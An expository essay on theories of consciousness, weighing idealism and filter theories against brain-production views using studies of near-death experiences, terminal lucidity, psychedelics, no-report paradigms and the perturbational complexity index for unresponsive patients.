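The best argument for idealism starts from the premise that people know directly that experience exists, but learn about matter only through experience. Like Russellian monists, idealists add that physics leaves out the inner nature of matter. Idealists need to explain only why some experiences look like matter from outside, and don't have to derive experience from physics.

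Kastrup must still explain how one mind splits into billions, which is roughly the reverse of the panpsychist's combination problem. He appeals to dissociative identity disorder, in which a patient seems to have several personalities. In 2015 Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described a woman who could see in some of her personalities and not in others. Her visual cortex responded normally to images when a sighted personality was in control, but the response disappeared when a blind one was. This division occurred in a person with a brain and correlated with a change in that brain, so it is no evidence that a mind could divide before there were any brains.

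### Koch's change of view

Koch's support for this view has attracted attention because he spent more than three decades looking for the neural correlates of consciousness and lost a bet with Chalmers that researchers would find them by 2023. *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, 2026) reports that Koch suggests it may be time to rethink the assumption that the brain produces consciousness. He does not dispute that injuries and anaesthetics can alter or remove awareness, but he now thinks the brain may shape something more fundamental.

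The Bial Foundation's *Consciousness* (2026), a notice for a talk he gave in Porto in April, lists three sources of his doubt, including the hard problem and modern physics, which makes it difficult to say what "physical" means. In the interview he discusses entangled particles, whose measured properties match however far apart they are, and physicists who deny that some properties have definite values before anyone observes them. He doesn't claim that quantum physics explains consciousness. This physics rules out the old picture of matter as tiny solid objects, but it gives little reason to think matter is mental, because Carroll's case for closure already uses quantum theory.

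His third source of doubt is extraordinary experiences, including his own. In 2020 he inhaled 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. His sense of self vanished, leaving only a bright light and a mixture of terror and ecstasy. A few years later, by Öz's account, he was sitting alone on a beach when the boundary between himself and the world dissolved. He called what he encountered "Mind at Large", a phrase from Aldous Huxley. The John Templeton Foundation says he encountered Mind at Large at a ceremony in Brazil involving ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink.

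Koch treats the experience as knowledge by acquaintance, Bertrand Russell's term for knowing something through direct awareness, rather than as scientific evidence, and concedes that he could be deluding himself. In *Famous Brain Scientist Loses His Mind*, Horgan reports that Koch also has a more practical reason for favoring idealism. Koch finds the evidence for physicalism no better than the evidence for idealism, and says idealism "enables me to live a happy, good life".

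Psychedelics often leave people certain that they have seen a deeper reality. According to the John Templeton Foundation, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that a single psychedelic experience makes people much more likely to think that other things, including non-living ones, are conscious. The drug may therefore produce certainty about a deeper reality whether or not that reality exists. Koch's philosophical reasons don't depend on his experience, though, and the strongest is the hard problem.

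### What would count as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence E favours one hypothesis over another:

LR = P(E | filter) / P(E | production).

A person updates their opinion by multiplying their prior odds on the filter view by this ratio. Both views predict that a large dose of propofol will make someone unresponsive, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same.

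Suppose, however, that a patient correctly describes an image that their eyes could not have seen. Say, for illustration, that the probability of this is 0.1 under the filter view and 0.0001 under the production view, allowing for luck and fraud. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, so someone who had put the odds at 9 to 1 against the filter view should now put them at about 111 to 1 in its favour. If the patient fails, the ratio is 0.9/0.9999, or about 0.9, so a single failure changes the odds only slightly.

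The evidence from brain damage may not be completely neutral either. Henry Molaison's inability to form new memories, for example, counts somewhat against the idea that the mind stores memories without the brain. A filter theorist can avoid this problem by saying that the brain shapes every detail of experience, including memory and judgement. The filter theory then fits the evidence as well as the production theory does, but it leaves the mind behind the filter with very little to do.

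### Near-death experiences

Some people who nearly die later describe leaving their body, travelling through a tunnel towards a light and feeling deep peace. Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025), in *Near-Death Experiences*, ask whether such reports challenge the assumption that brain activity alone produces consciousness. When the heart stops, a person faints within seconds and the EEG soon goes flat. A clear, elaborate experience during that time would be hard for a physicalist to explain.

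Sam Parnia, a doctor who studies resuscitation, set out to test whether people who report leaving their bodies actually see anything. For the first study, AWARE, his team put images on about a thousand high shelves in 15 hospitals, facing upwards so that only someone near the ceiling could see them. According to *AWARE NDE Studies* in the Psi Encyclopedia, a website about psychical research, the team interviewed 140 cardiac arrest survivors. Nine had near-death experiences, and two of these described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. But 78% of the cardiac arrests, including those of both these patients, happened in rooms without shelves.

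One of them, a 57-year-old man, said he had looked down from a corner of the room at a heavily built bald man in blue. He also remembered an automated voice saying "shock the patient". Medical records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with such a voice, and the man in blue had been there. The researchers thought the patient might have been aware for as long as three minutes.

This is the most interesting case from the study, but it has ordinary explanations. The patient had been talking to a nurse until his heart stopped, and he saw the man in blue again the next day. The review *What happens in the brain when we die?* notes that the study did not rule out that patients had reconstructed memories from expectations and prior knowledge. Chest compressions also keep some blood flowing. According to *Lapses of the Heart*, areas of the brain with no flow, low flow and increased flow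 may exist side by side soon after an arrest, which could allow brief local activity. The team did not record EEG, so his cortical activity is unknown.

The second study, AWARE II, took place at 25 hospitals. A tablet above the patient's head showed images while earpieces played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes, according to Freethink's *Study finds CPR patients may frequently have near-death experiences*. The team also measured EEG and the oxygen in the brain. Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023) report in *AWAreness during REsuscitation* that 53 of 567 patients survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven of the 28 had memories that suggested consciousness, and six of these had what the team called a transcendent "recalled experience of death". Nobody identified the image. One person identified the fruits, though Psi Encyclopedia says that none of the 28 explicitly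 remembered hearing them.

How strongly this counts against the filter view depends on how likely the view says each person was to see the image. If the chance was one in ten, all six would fail about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so the result would only about halve the odds that the view is right. If the chance was one in two, all six would fail only once in 64 times. Both calculations assume that the tablet was working for all six.

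Parnia and colleagues also found EEG rhythms that they considered consistent with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. Huppert, Roellke and colleagues analysed 53 interpretable recordings (a separate count from the 53 survivors) in *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness and changes in regional cerebral oxygenation*. Cortical activity was suppressed in 47%. Near-normal rhythms appeared in 40%, but more than half of these were delta waves, typical of deep sleep.

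The study cannot connect these rhythms to the near-death experiences. Greyson and van Lommel (2024) point out in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity* that only two of the 28 interviewed patients had EEG data, and neither remembered anything explicitly. For the same reason, the study cannot show that any of the experiences happened while the cortex was silent.

### Surgery with the circulation stopped

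Testing is easier when surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, because they know in advance when the circulation will stop. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, tried the tablet and headphones with 36 such patients. They interviewed 35 afterwards, and none remembered the image or the words.

Three of the 35 patients named the right fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind, which the team considered a possible sign of unconscious learning. But apples, pears and bananas are easy guesses. Someone choosing three at random from five common fruits would pick these one time in ten, so about three or four of 35 people would be right by chance. Only a comparison group that never heard the words could show whether the patients did better than that.

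Three patients remembered something related to the procedure. One recalled a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place, and another recalled a nurse trying to draw blood after the operation. The equipment produced usable EEG recordings for only nine patients, none of whom had memories. During the stoppage, six of the recordings were flat and three showed delta waves.

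### Electrical surges in dying brains

Some physicalists have tried to explain near-death experiences with bursts of brain activity shortly before death. In 2023 Gang Xu and colleagues published *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, a study of four comatose patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. In two of them, fast gamma waves increased by between 2 and 391 times, depending on the brain area and frequency. The increase was so large partly because some of these areas had been nearly silent beforehand. Gamma waves often accompany conscious perception, though researchers disagree about how closely.

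In *Do not go gently into that good night*, Koch (2023) asks whether two of the four patients briefly woke and experienced something, and answers "Perhaps". Muscles can produce similar signals, but they probably don't explain all of the data. He was more worried about epileptic seizures, which can happen as neurons run out of oxygen. The other two patients showed only slow waves, followed by a flat line, and all four died without being able to report anything.

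*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* describes one patient whose heart stopped during EEG monitoring. He was 87 and had had a brain haemorrhage and seizures, so his brain was far from typical. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, a critique, points out that his gamma waves intensified in the 30 seconds before his heart stopped and that the surge did not persist afterwards.

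These recordings show that a dying brain can be active for longer than doctors once assumed, but not that the activity comes with experience. The best-developed physicalist explanation of near-death experiences, a model called NEPTUNE, draws on much more than surges. In *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) suggest that falling oxygen and rising carbon dioxide make neurons more excitable and trigger a release of chemicals such as serotonin and endorphins, which could produce visions and calm. Disturbed activity where the temporal and parietal lobes meet could make people feel that they are outside their bodies, as electrical stimulation there sometimes does.

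Near-death experiences can also happen to people who only think they are in danger, and Koch had a similar experience after taking a drug. So neither dying nor a flat EEG is required, which is a good reason to look for causes in the brain.

Greyson and Pehlivanova reply, in a UVA Health account of their critique, that the model lacks empirical data and does not explain features of spontaneous out-of-body experiences, such as a view from outside the body. According to IFLScience, Martial's team concedes that it does not know which combinations of processes are necessary or sufficient. NEPTUNE therefore describes how a brain might produce such experiences, but nobody has yet used it to predict who will have one.

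### Terminal lucidity

People with advanced dementia sometimes recognise relatives or talk clearly after months of confusion. Researchers call this paradoxical lucidity, or terminal lucidity if it happens shortly before death. Filter theorists would say the mind was intact all along and the failing brain briefly stopped obstructing it.

Many of the older reports are anecdotes. *Lucidity*, a review, counts fewer than 70 case reports and general statements by healthcare workers from before 1975. In 41 of 49 cases, the episode of lucidity came in the last week of life. That pattern may partly reflect which stories people thought worth telling, because surveys don't show it. *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity* (Kim, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 538 current and former caregivers of people with dementia. About 62% reported seeing an episode,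 but only 10% of episodes happened within a week of death, and 71% lasted less than half an hour.

The first prospective study, *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025), asked caregivers to keep a log rather than rely on distant memories. It enrolled 151 patients, and caregivers of 93 (62%) reported lucidity, with 267 events in all. Possible triggers included music, anniversaries and changes in medication. Caregivers judged for themselves what counted as clarity, and some may have counted an ordinary good day. Only about 11% of eligible patients took part, so the 62% rate may not be typical.

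Still, the episodes seem to be common. The usual physicalist explanation is that dementia kills some neurons and disrupts communication between the surviving ones, so abilities may return for a while if communication improves, as it could after a change of drug. But researchers have not identified the mechanism, and it is hard to say how much function a badly damaged brain could recover.

The filter view has the same gap, since it needs to explain why the filter suddenly improved. The evidence against production would be much stronger if a person recovered a memory after scans had shown that the tissue needed to store it was gone. Nobody has documented such a case, and researchers do not yet know enough about where the brain stores particular memories to be sure of recognising one.

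### Psychedelics and the quieter brain

In *The Doors of Perception* (1954), Huxley suggested that the brain works as a "reducing valve" and that mescaline partly opens it. Brain scans later seemed to support him. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues injected 30 volunteers with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and found only decreases in blood flow and a related signal. The largest decreases were in highly connected regions such as the thalamus and the posterior cingulate cortex. People with larger decreases in part of the frontal cortex reported stronger effects. The result surprised the researchers, and Kastrup and others cited it in support of idealism.

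But psychedelics don't always reduce measured brain activity. Franz Vollenweider and colleagues found in 1997 that psilocybin taken by mouth increased the brain's use of glucose, especially in the frontal lobes. In 2016 Carhart-Harris's own group found that LSD increased blood flow to the visual cortex, and that people with larger increases had stronger hallucinations. Blood flow is also an indirect measure of neural activity, and drugs that act on serotonin can affect blood vessels as well as neurons.

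Later studies looked at how varied the activity was. In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues reanalysed magnetic recordings from people who had taken psilocybin, LSD or ketamine. They turned each signal into a string of ones and zeros and measured how hard it was to compress. The string 0101010101 can be shortened to "01 five times", but 0110100010 has no such short description. All three drugs made the signals less compressible than a placebo did. In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues scanned seven people repeatedly and found that a high dose of psilocybin disrupted the usual coordination between brain regions more than three times as much as the stimulant methylphenidate.

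Brain activity can become quieter and more varied at the same time. A stadium crowd is loud when it chants in unison and quieter when everyone talks to their neighbour, but the conversations contain much more information. Physicalists can therefore say that psychedelics weaken the patterns that normally constrain perception and the sense of self. This explains why experience might become stranger and richer, but it does not explain why any of these patterns should feel like something.

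A further difficulty is that filter theorists disagree about what their theory predicts. James thought the barrier was lowest when the brain was fully active, whereas Huxley's modern followers expect more experience when activity falls. If Huxley's followers are right, patients under deep anaesthesia or with a flat EEG should have the richest experiences, yet most remember nothing. A filter theorist may say that these patients had the experiences and forgot them, but then nobody can test that claim using their reports.

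### A result that production forbids

If the brain produces experience, nobody can learn something that no signal has brought to their brain, or have an experience while the parts of the brain that produce it are inactive. Surgery with stopped circulation could test both predictions. Once electrodes confirmed that the cortex was inactive, a computer would choose a random six-digit number and show it on a screen facing the ceiling until activity returned. Nobody in the operating theatre would know the number, and an interviewer who didn't know it either would question the patient before anyone else discussed the operation with them. The patient would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number, whereas they could guess one of ten pictures fairly easily.

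A flat scalp EEG would not rule out activity deep in the brain, but such activity would hardly help a physicalist explain how the patient had read the number. A physicalist could more easily explain a vivid memory with no verified details, because the patient might have formed it before the cortex went silent or while waking up. A filter theorist would also have to explain how a silent brain stored the memory, since the patient would need that brain to report it.

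No confirmed case exists of a person perceiving events while their brain was inactive. The most cited case is that of Pam Reynolds, an American singer whose surgeons cooled her and stopped her circulation in 1991 to repair an aneurysm. She later described the surgical saw and a conversation among the staff. Her doctors were monitoring her brain closely, but the events she described accurately happened before they stopped her circulation, while she was under anaesthesia, which does not always remove awareness.

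A successful test would be very strong evidence against the view that the brain produces experience, but repeated failures would count only against filter theories that expect minds to perceive without brains. Kastrup's idealism treats the brain as the way a person's mental activity appears from outside, so it can accept that a person's perception stops when their brain does.

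## Why theories are tested on the human brain, and how consciousness is detected there

Nobody has run an experiment that settles whether the brain produces experience. Meanwhile, most consciousness researchers look for the brain activity that accompanies each experience, and leave the question of why the two go together until later.

### Correlates first

Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, argued for working in this order. At the time most neuroscientists didn't mention consciousness, partly because they saw no useful way to approach it. Crick and Koch started from a fact that hardly anyone disputes: people are aware of only some of what goes on in their heads. For example, someone can recall their grandfather's first name and have no idea how they did it. So at any moment some active neurons correlate with consciousness and others don't. Crick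 and Koch wanted to know what makes the difference, including where the relevant neurons are, whether they belong to a particular type, and what is special about their connections and their firing.

Francis Crick and Christof Koch did not define consciousness precisely, because they thought an early definition would mislead people. They also chose not to argue about what consciousness is for, whether octopuses have it, or whether one person's red looks like another's. They studied vision because monkeys see much as humans do and physiologists already knew a lot about how monkeys see. This choice relied on an assumption they called tentative, that all forms of consciousness, including pain, share one basic mechanism or a few. If that is wrong, a theory that fits vision perfectly might explain little about pain.

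Their method has lasted better than their hypothesis that oscillations in the cortex are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers writes in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that this idea has faded a little, and that there are now so many proposed correlates that one could speak of a "neural correlate zoo".

### The only system nobody doubts

To find a correlate of consciousness, researchers need a subject that is definitely conscious and a way to tell when it is. No instrument detects experience directly. David Gamez's *The Measurement of Consciousness* gives the example of a short computer program that prints "Yes" when someone types "Are you conscious?" It also prints "Yes" when asked whether it is a kitten. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whose answers count as evidence of consciousness.

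Gamez proposes that consciousness science needs a "platinum standard", a physical system that researchers simply assume to be conscious at least some of the time. He compares it to the first working definition of the metre, which was the length of a particular platinum-iridium bar. Nobody could check whether the bar was a metre long, because other lengths were checked against it. In his view, the normally functioning adult human brain is the only system we can choose as the standard with confidence, because each of us is certain of being conscious and other adults have similar brains. Nobody has this certainty about newborn babies, birds or computers.

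Researchers should fit a theory of consciousness to human adults before applying it to anything else, because adults can report their experiences. Bats can't confirm or deny a theory's claim that they are conscious. But if the same theory also implies that people are conscious in dreamless sleep, or unconscious while describing a sunset, researchers can check those claims against people's reports.

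Gamez makes several assumptions that no experiment can test. He assumes that a person's reports during an experiment vary with their experience, and that the person could in principle report every aspect of that experience. He also assumes that, given the actual laws of nature, physically identical brains have the same experiences. He regards the results of consciousness science as true only given these assumptions.

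Tests on human brains alone may miss some links between matter and experience. They also can't separate things that always occur together. For example, every firing neuron in a healthy brain has blood nearby, so ordinary experiments could not show whether an experience requires only the firing or also the haemoglobin in the blood. In *Physical Theories of Consciousness*, Gamez suggests leaving out such passive ingredients, but admits that this practical choice goes beyond the evidence.

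### Why dualists can use the same method

None of these assumptions says that experience is physical, and property dualists already accept that identical brains have identical experiences.

If causal closure holds, a non-physical experience cannot cause what a person says about it, which makes it harder to explain why reports are evidence of experience. Gamez deals with this by assuming that the neural correlate of an experience causes the report, and that the experience always varies with the correlate. Epiphenomenalists accept both assumptions. Interactionists would disagree about what causes the report, but they can still treat it as evidence.

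In *Towards the Neuronal Correlates of Consciousness*, Koch writes that he and Crick think concentrating on correlates for now is the quickest way to make measurable progress. He has since moved towards idealism, but this gives him no reason to withdraw any of his data.

Panpsychism is harder to reconcile with Gamez's assumptions. If all matter is always conscious, then a deeply anaesthetised brain has experiences that its owner can never report, and Gamez accepts that his assumptions exclude this possibility. A panpsychist could answer that the research is about which matter contributes to the *person's* experience, and that reports are a reasonable guide to that.

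### Whether correlates can add up to an explanation

Critics object that the programme could succeed completely and still explain nothing. Closer To Truth's *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness* raises this objection even for neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a particular experience.

A list of neural correlates won't solve the hard problem of why brain states come with experience, but researchers want more than a list. Gamez hopes for a mathematical theory that would convert descriptions of brain states into descriptions of experiences, and the reverse. Researchers could test it by predicting what someone will say from a recording of their brain, or predicting the recording from what they say. Such a theory could be useful without solving the hard problem. Astronomers can use Newton's law of gravitation to calculate the force between the Earth and the Sun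 from their masses and the distance between them, although the law doesn't explain why masses attract each other.

A theory like this would predict experiences that nobody had yet reported, as researchers predicted the colour olo from the properties of cone cells. That would be a large advance on current theories, though it would not end the dispute between physicalists and dualists.

### Comparing what people see with what they miss

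Besides using binocular rivalry, researchers often look for correlates of consciousness by masking a stimulus. An experimenter flashes a picture for about 30 milliseconds among scrambled images, and people say they saw no picture. Gamez describes how people shown a face this way still guess which face it was more accurately than chance, and how the electrical conductivity of their skin changes. If the experimenter leaves a longer gap before the scrambled image, people see the picture clearly. Researchers then subtract the brain activity recorded when people don't see the picture from the activity recorded when they do.

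For years, studies using this subtraction found that when people saw the picture, their frontal and parietal cortex was more active, and an EEG wave called the P3b appeared roughly a third of a second or more after the picture was shown. Many researchers took these to be signatures of consciousness.

Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, point out that experience is private, so experimenters need people to press a button or say something to show whether they saw the stimulus on each trial. Someone who saw a rabbit also has to recognise it as what the experimenter wants, remember it and choose a button. Subtracting brain activity on unseen trials from activity on seen trials therefore mixes the experience with these other processes. According to Kronemer (2022), decisions and preparations can contaminate the signal even when people report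 several seconds later.

Pitts and colleagues varied both whether people saw a stimulus and whether they needed it for their task. When people saw a stimulus that they didn't need, an earlier EEG signal over the visual areas still appeared but the P3b did not. Cohen (2024) notes that in several later experiments the P3b or the frontal and parietal activity disappeared when people did not have to report. In one, people looked at animals and objects and reported what they saw on half of the trials. The P3b appeared only when they reported, although they saw the same things on the other trials.

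However, people who have nothing to report may pay less attention, and perhaps they also see less. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that people's experience was degraded when they did not have to report, but that this did not change the size of the P3b. A weaker experience therefore cannot explain why the P3b disappears when people don't report. This is good evidence that the P3b reflects something people do with an experience.

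### A rivalry experiment without buttons

Researchers who don't ask people to report what they see need another way to find out. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used eye movements. When people watch stripes drift to the left, their eyes repeatedly follow the stripes slowly and then jump back to the right. If one eye is shown stripes drifting left and the other is shown stripes drifting right, the person's experience alternates between the two, and both eyes follow whichever direction the person currently sees. The movement is a reflex, so the person doesn't have to decide anything.

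The experiment went as follows:

1. People pressed buttons to say which direction they saw. Their eye movements matched the buttons, so the researchers could now rely on the eyes.
2. The researchers scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, while they reported the alternations and while they only watched.
3. In a "replay" condition, both eyes saw the same stripes, and the direction really did change.
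4. The researchers subtracted activity during replay from activity during rivalry, once for reporting and once for watching.

When participants reported what they saw, rivalry produced extra activity in the frontal cortex, as in earlier studies. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, almost all of this extra activity disappeared when they didn't have to report. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this frontal activity reflects reporting and introspection, and does not drive the changes in what people see.

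The result surprised researchers because, as *The No-Report Paradigm* explains, many had taken the frontal activity as a sign that higher-order processes are essential to conscious experience. But it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. People see the same two things during replay as during rivalry, so the subtraction removes whatever activity represents those contents. Block stresses in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* that the remaining activity concerns the switches between experiences. Some frontal areas still responded to switches when people only watched, and fMRI can miss activity that electrodes pick up.

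Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues used electrodes to record from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had never learned to report anything, and could tell from the recordings which of the two images each monkey was seeing. Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known advocate of the global workspace theory, collects such results in a lecture at the Collège de France (Dehaene 2026). He gives the share of neurons whose firing follows the monkey's perception as about 20% in the earliest visual areas, 40% in the middle ones, 90% in the inferior temporal cortex and 60–90% in the side of the prefrontal cortex. He concludes that Logothetis's results hold with or without a report. He also notes an awkward 2020 finding by Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao that face cells in the inferior temporal cortex carry information about both the face the monkey is seeing and the one it isn't.

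### The bored monkey

Block does not think the electrode recordings settle the matter either. The monkeys spend hours looking at drifting stripes with nothing to do. A person in that position might well think "up again" whenever the stripes seemed to move up. Such thoughts would change in step with the experience, so the electrodes might be recording the thoughts instead. Block also warns that sensitive enough equipment might decode almost anything from anywhere in the brain, because the brain's parts are so heavily connected. He cares about where decoding works best across many situations.

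Block proposes an experiment in which people have experiences but no thoughts about them. One approach is to make switches in perception impossible to notice. In 2015 Jan Brascamp and colleagues showed the two eyes different patterns of randomly moving dots, similar enough that people couldn't tell when their perception switched from one to the other. The switches came with very little frontal or parietal activity. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the prefrontal cortex can reply that if people don't notice a change, their experience may not have changed. Block's opponents think that a content nobody could think about or report isn't conscious in the first place, so for them the experiment eliminates the conscious experience it was meant to study.

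No-report methods still depend partly on reports. Frässle's group trusted eye movements because they had matched people's button presses. Kronemer's group inferred from people's pupils and eyes whether they had seen something, but the method had to learn from trials on which people reported whether they had. If there were experiences that nobody could ever report, the method would miss them too. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, go further and argue that no measurement can establish a second kind of consciousness that exists without any access to it.

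No-report experiments can still show that a signal is *not* needed for an experience that a person later confirms having. They are much weaker at showing that what remains is the experience itself. (The Cogitate collaboration, which tested two rival theories, dealt with this partly by showing people things that were irrelevant to their task.)

### Measuring whether someone is conscious at all

Rivalry experiments begin with people who are awake, but doctors often need to find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious at all. The patient may be unable to hear a question, understand it or move. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, explains that researchers have therefore tried to bypass the senses, the muscles and the need to perform a task by stimulating the cortex directly and recording its response.

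*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the best-tested measure of this kind. Measuring PCI takes five steps.

1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and makes neurons in a patch of cortex fire. The researchers repeat this a few hundred times.
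2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the first 300 milliseconds of the response, and the researchers average the recordings to remove unrelated activity.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced these voltages. It then fills in a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the response is significantly stronger than the activity before the pulse and 0 everywhere else.
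4. A compression program of the kind that shrinks computer files goes through the table and counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe it.
5. The researchers divide that count by roughly what they would get from a random table of the same size with the same share of ones.

The last two steps amount to

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H),

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p the share of ones. Suppose the table has 100,000 entries and a tenth of them are ones. H is then about 0.47, and a random table would contain about 2,800 distinct patterns. If the real table contains 1,400, the PCI is about 0.5. Without this division, a table containing very few ones would get a low score just for being mostly empty.

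A high PCI requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place. Casali's team illustrated this with one volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a changing chain of activity across the cortex, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A much stronger pulse in deep sleep spread across the cortex, but most areas did the same thing at the same time, so the table was easy to compress and the PCI was only 0.23.

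The team calculated the index for 208 sessions with 52 people:

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unresponsive under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but with no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (slight but definite signs) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
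| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The three drugs work in different ways, but they all lowered the PCI to a similar level. One sleeper had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep and described a dream when woken. This matters because a dreaming person is as unresponsive as someone in dreamless sleep.

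### How well the index has held up

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then tested the index on a larger group of 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, some were unconscious, and some were unresponsive but later described vivid experiences, as people often do after ketamine. A cut-off of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error.

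That result is excellent, but it makes the test look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 150 people. Even if they had chosen it using other people, finding no errors in 150 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. It identified 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious (94.7%). Of the 43 in a vegetative state, nine had a high PCI like that of conscious people, and such patients were more likely to recover consciousness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar results from an independent test of 24 patients. The index was high in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones.

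If the pulse lands on damaged cortex, there may be no response to measure, so researchers need a scan to aim the coil. A low score also doesn't prove that a patient is unconscious, since the index missed two minimally conscious patients.

### The woman who imagined playing tennis

Other researchers have tried to get something closer to a report from patients who cannot move. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. During fMRI scans, they asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to rest. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, after the tennis instruction, and in areas that people use to find their way around after the house instruction. The researchers could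 not distinguish her responses from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" had triggered this activity automatically, without awareness. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in language areas. The woman's responses lasted the full 30 seconds, until she was told to rest, and occurred in the areas involved in the imagined activity. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those areas.

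One volunteer is a weak control, and a healthy person who ignores a sentence may differ from an injured one who hears it. Stronger evidence came in 2010, when Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues used the two tasks as a code. They asked a patient to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no", then asked about his family, for instance whether his father's name was Alexander. His brain activity matched the correct answer for five of six questions and was unclear for the sixth. The questions didn't contain the answers, so it is hard to see how a word in them could have triggered the right response automatically. By any reasonable definition, the patient was reporting his answers without using his muscles.

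### How common hidden awareness is

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres in Europe and North America. Of these, 241 did not visibly respond to any command at the bedside. When asked to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, for example, 60 of the 241 (25%) showed the expected brain activity on fMRI, EEG or both. Clinicians call such brain activity without a visible response cognitive motor dissociation.

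*Can she hear me?*, a review of what such patients may experience, gives a rate of "up to 1 in 4" among patients diagnosed as vegetative, which is a little high. The 241 included people who did not obey commands but already showed signs of consciousness, such as following an object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply that about 28 of the 60 came from the roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, a rate of one in five.

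The test also misses many people. Among 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) showed a response in the scanner or on EEG. The mental tasks are harder than squeezing a hand, because the patient has to remember the instruction and keep going for minutes. Even among healthy volunteers, the detection rate ranged from 70% to 100%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. If the test misses the same share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, their true proportion would be far above 25%, but nobody knows whether it does.

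More worryingly, fMRI and EEG hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is natural, because patients drift in and out of awareness and each method misses many cases. But with agreement this low, it would be unwise to rely much on one positive result from one method. The proportion of hidden responders also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patient. The 25% figure shows that hidden responders are not rare, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many unresponsive patients worldwide are aware.

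### Checking a measure when nobody can answer

A patient who answers questions by imagining tennis confirms their own awareness, but a high PCI alone does not provide that confirmation. Gamez does not count damaged brains as platinum standards, so researchers have to infer any conclusions about them from healthy brains.

Early thermometers had a similar problem. People first judged them by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, then came to trust them at temperatures no one could judge by touch, because different kinds of thermometer agreed with one another and the readings fitted a growing body of physics. Researchers can try to establish trust in measures of consciousness in the same way. *Measures of metabolism and complexity in the brain* reports four patients who gave no behavioural response but had both a high PCI and a well-preserved rate of energy use in the brain.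 Later recovery is another check, though a patient who recovers may not have been conscious when tested.

The chance that a vegetative patient with a high PCI is conscious depends partly on how often unconscious patients also have a high PCI. If one in five vegetative patients is conscious, and PCI is high in 95% of those who are and 5% of those who are not, a patient with a high PCI has about an 83% chance of being conscious. If PCI is high in 20% of those who are not, the chance falls to 54%. The benchmark group suggests that the true rate is closer to 5%, but those were mostly healthy people who were asleep or anaesthetised. Nobody can directly measure the rate in unconscious people with severe brain injuries, because that would require already knowing which patients are unconscious.

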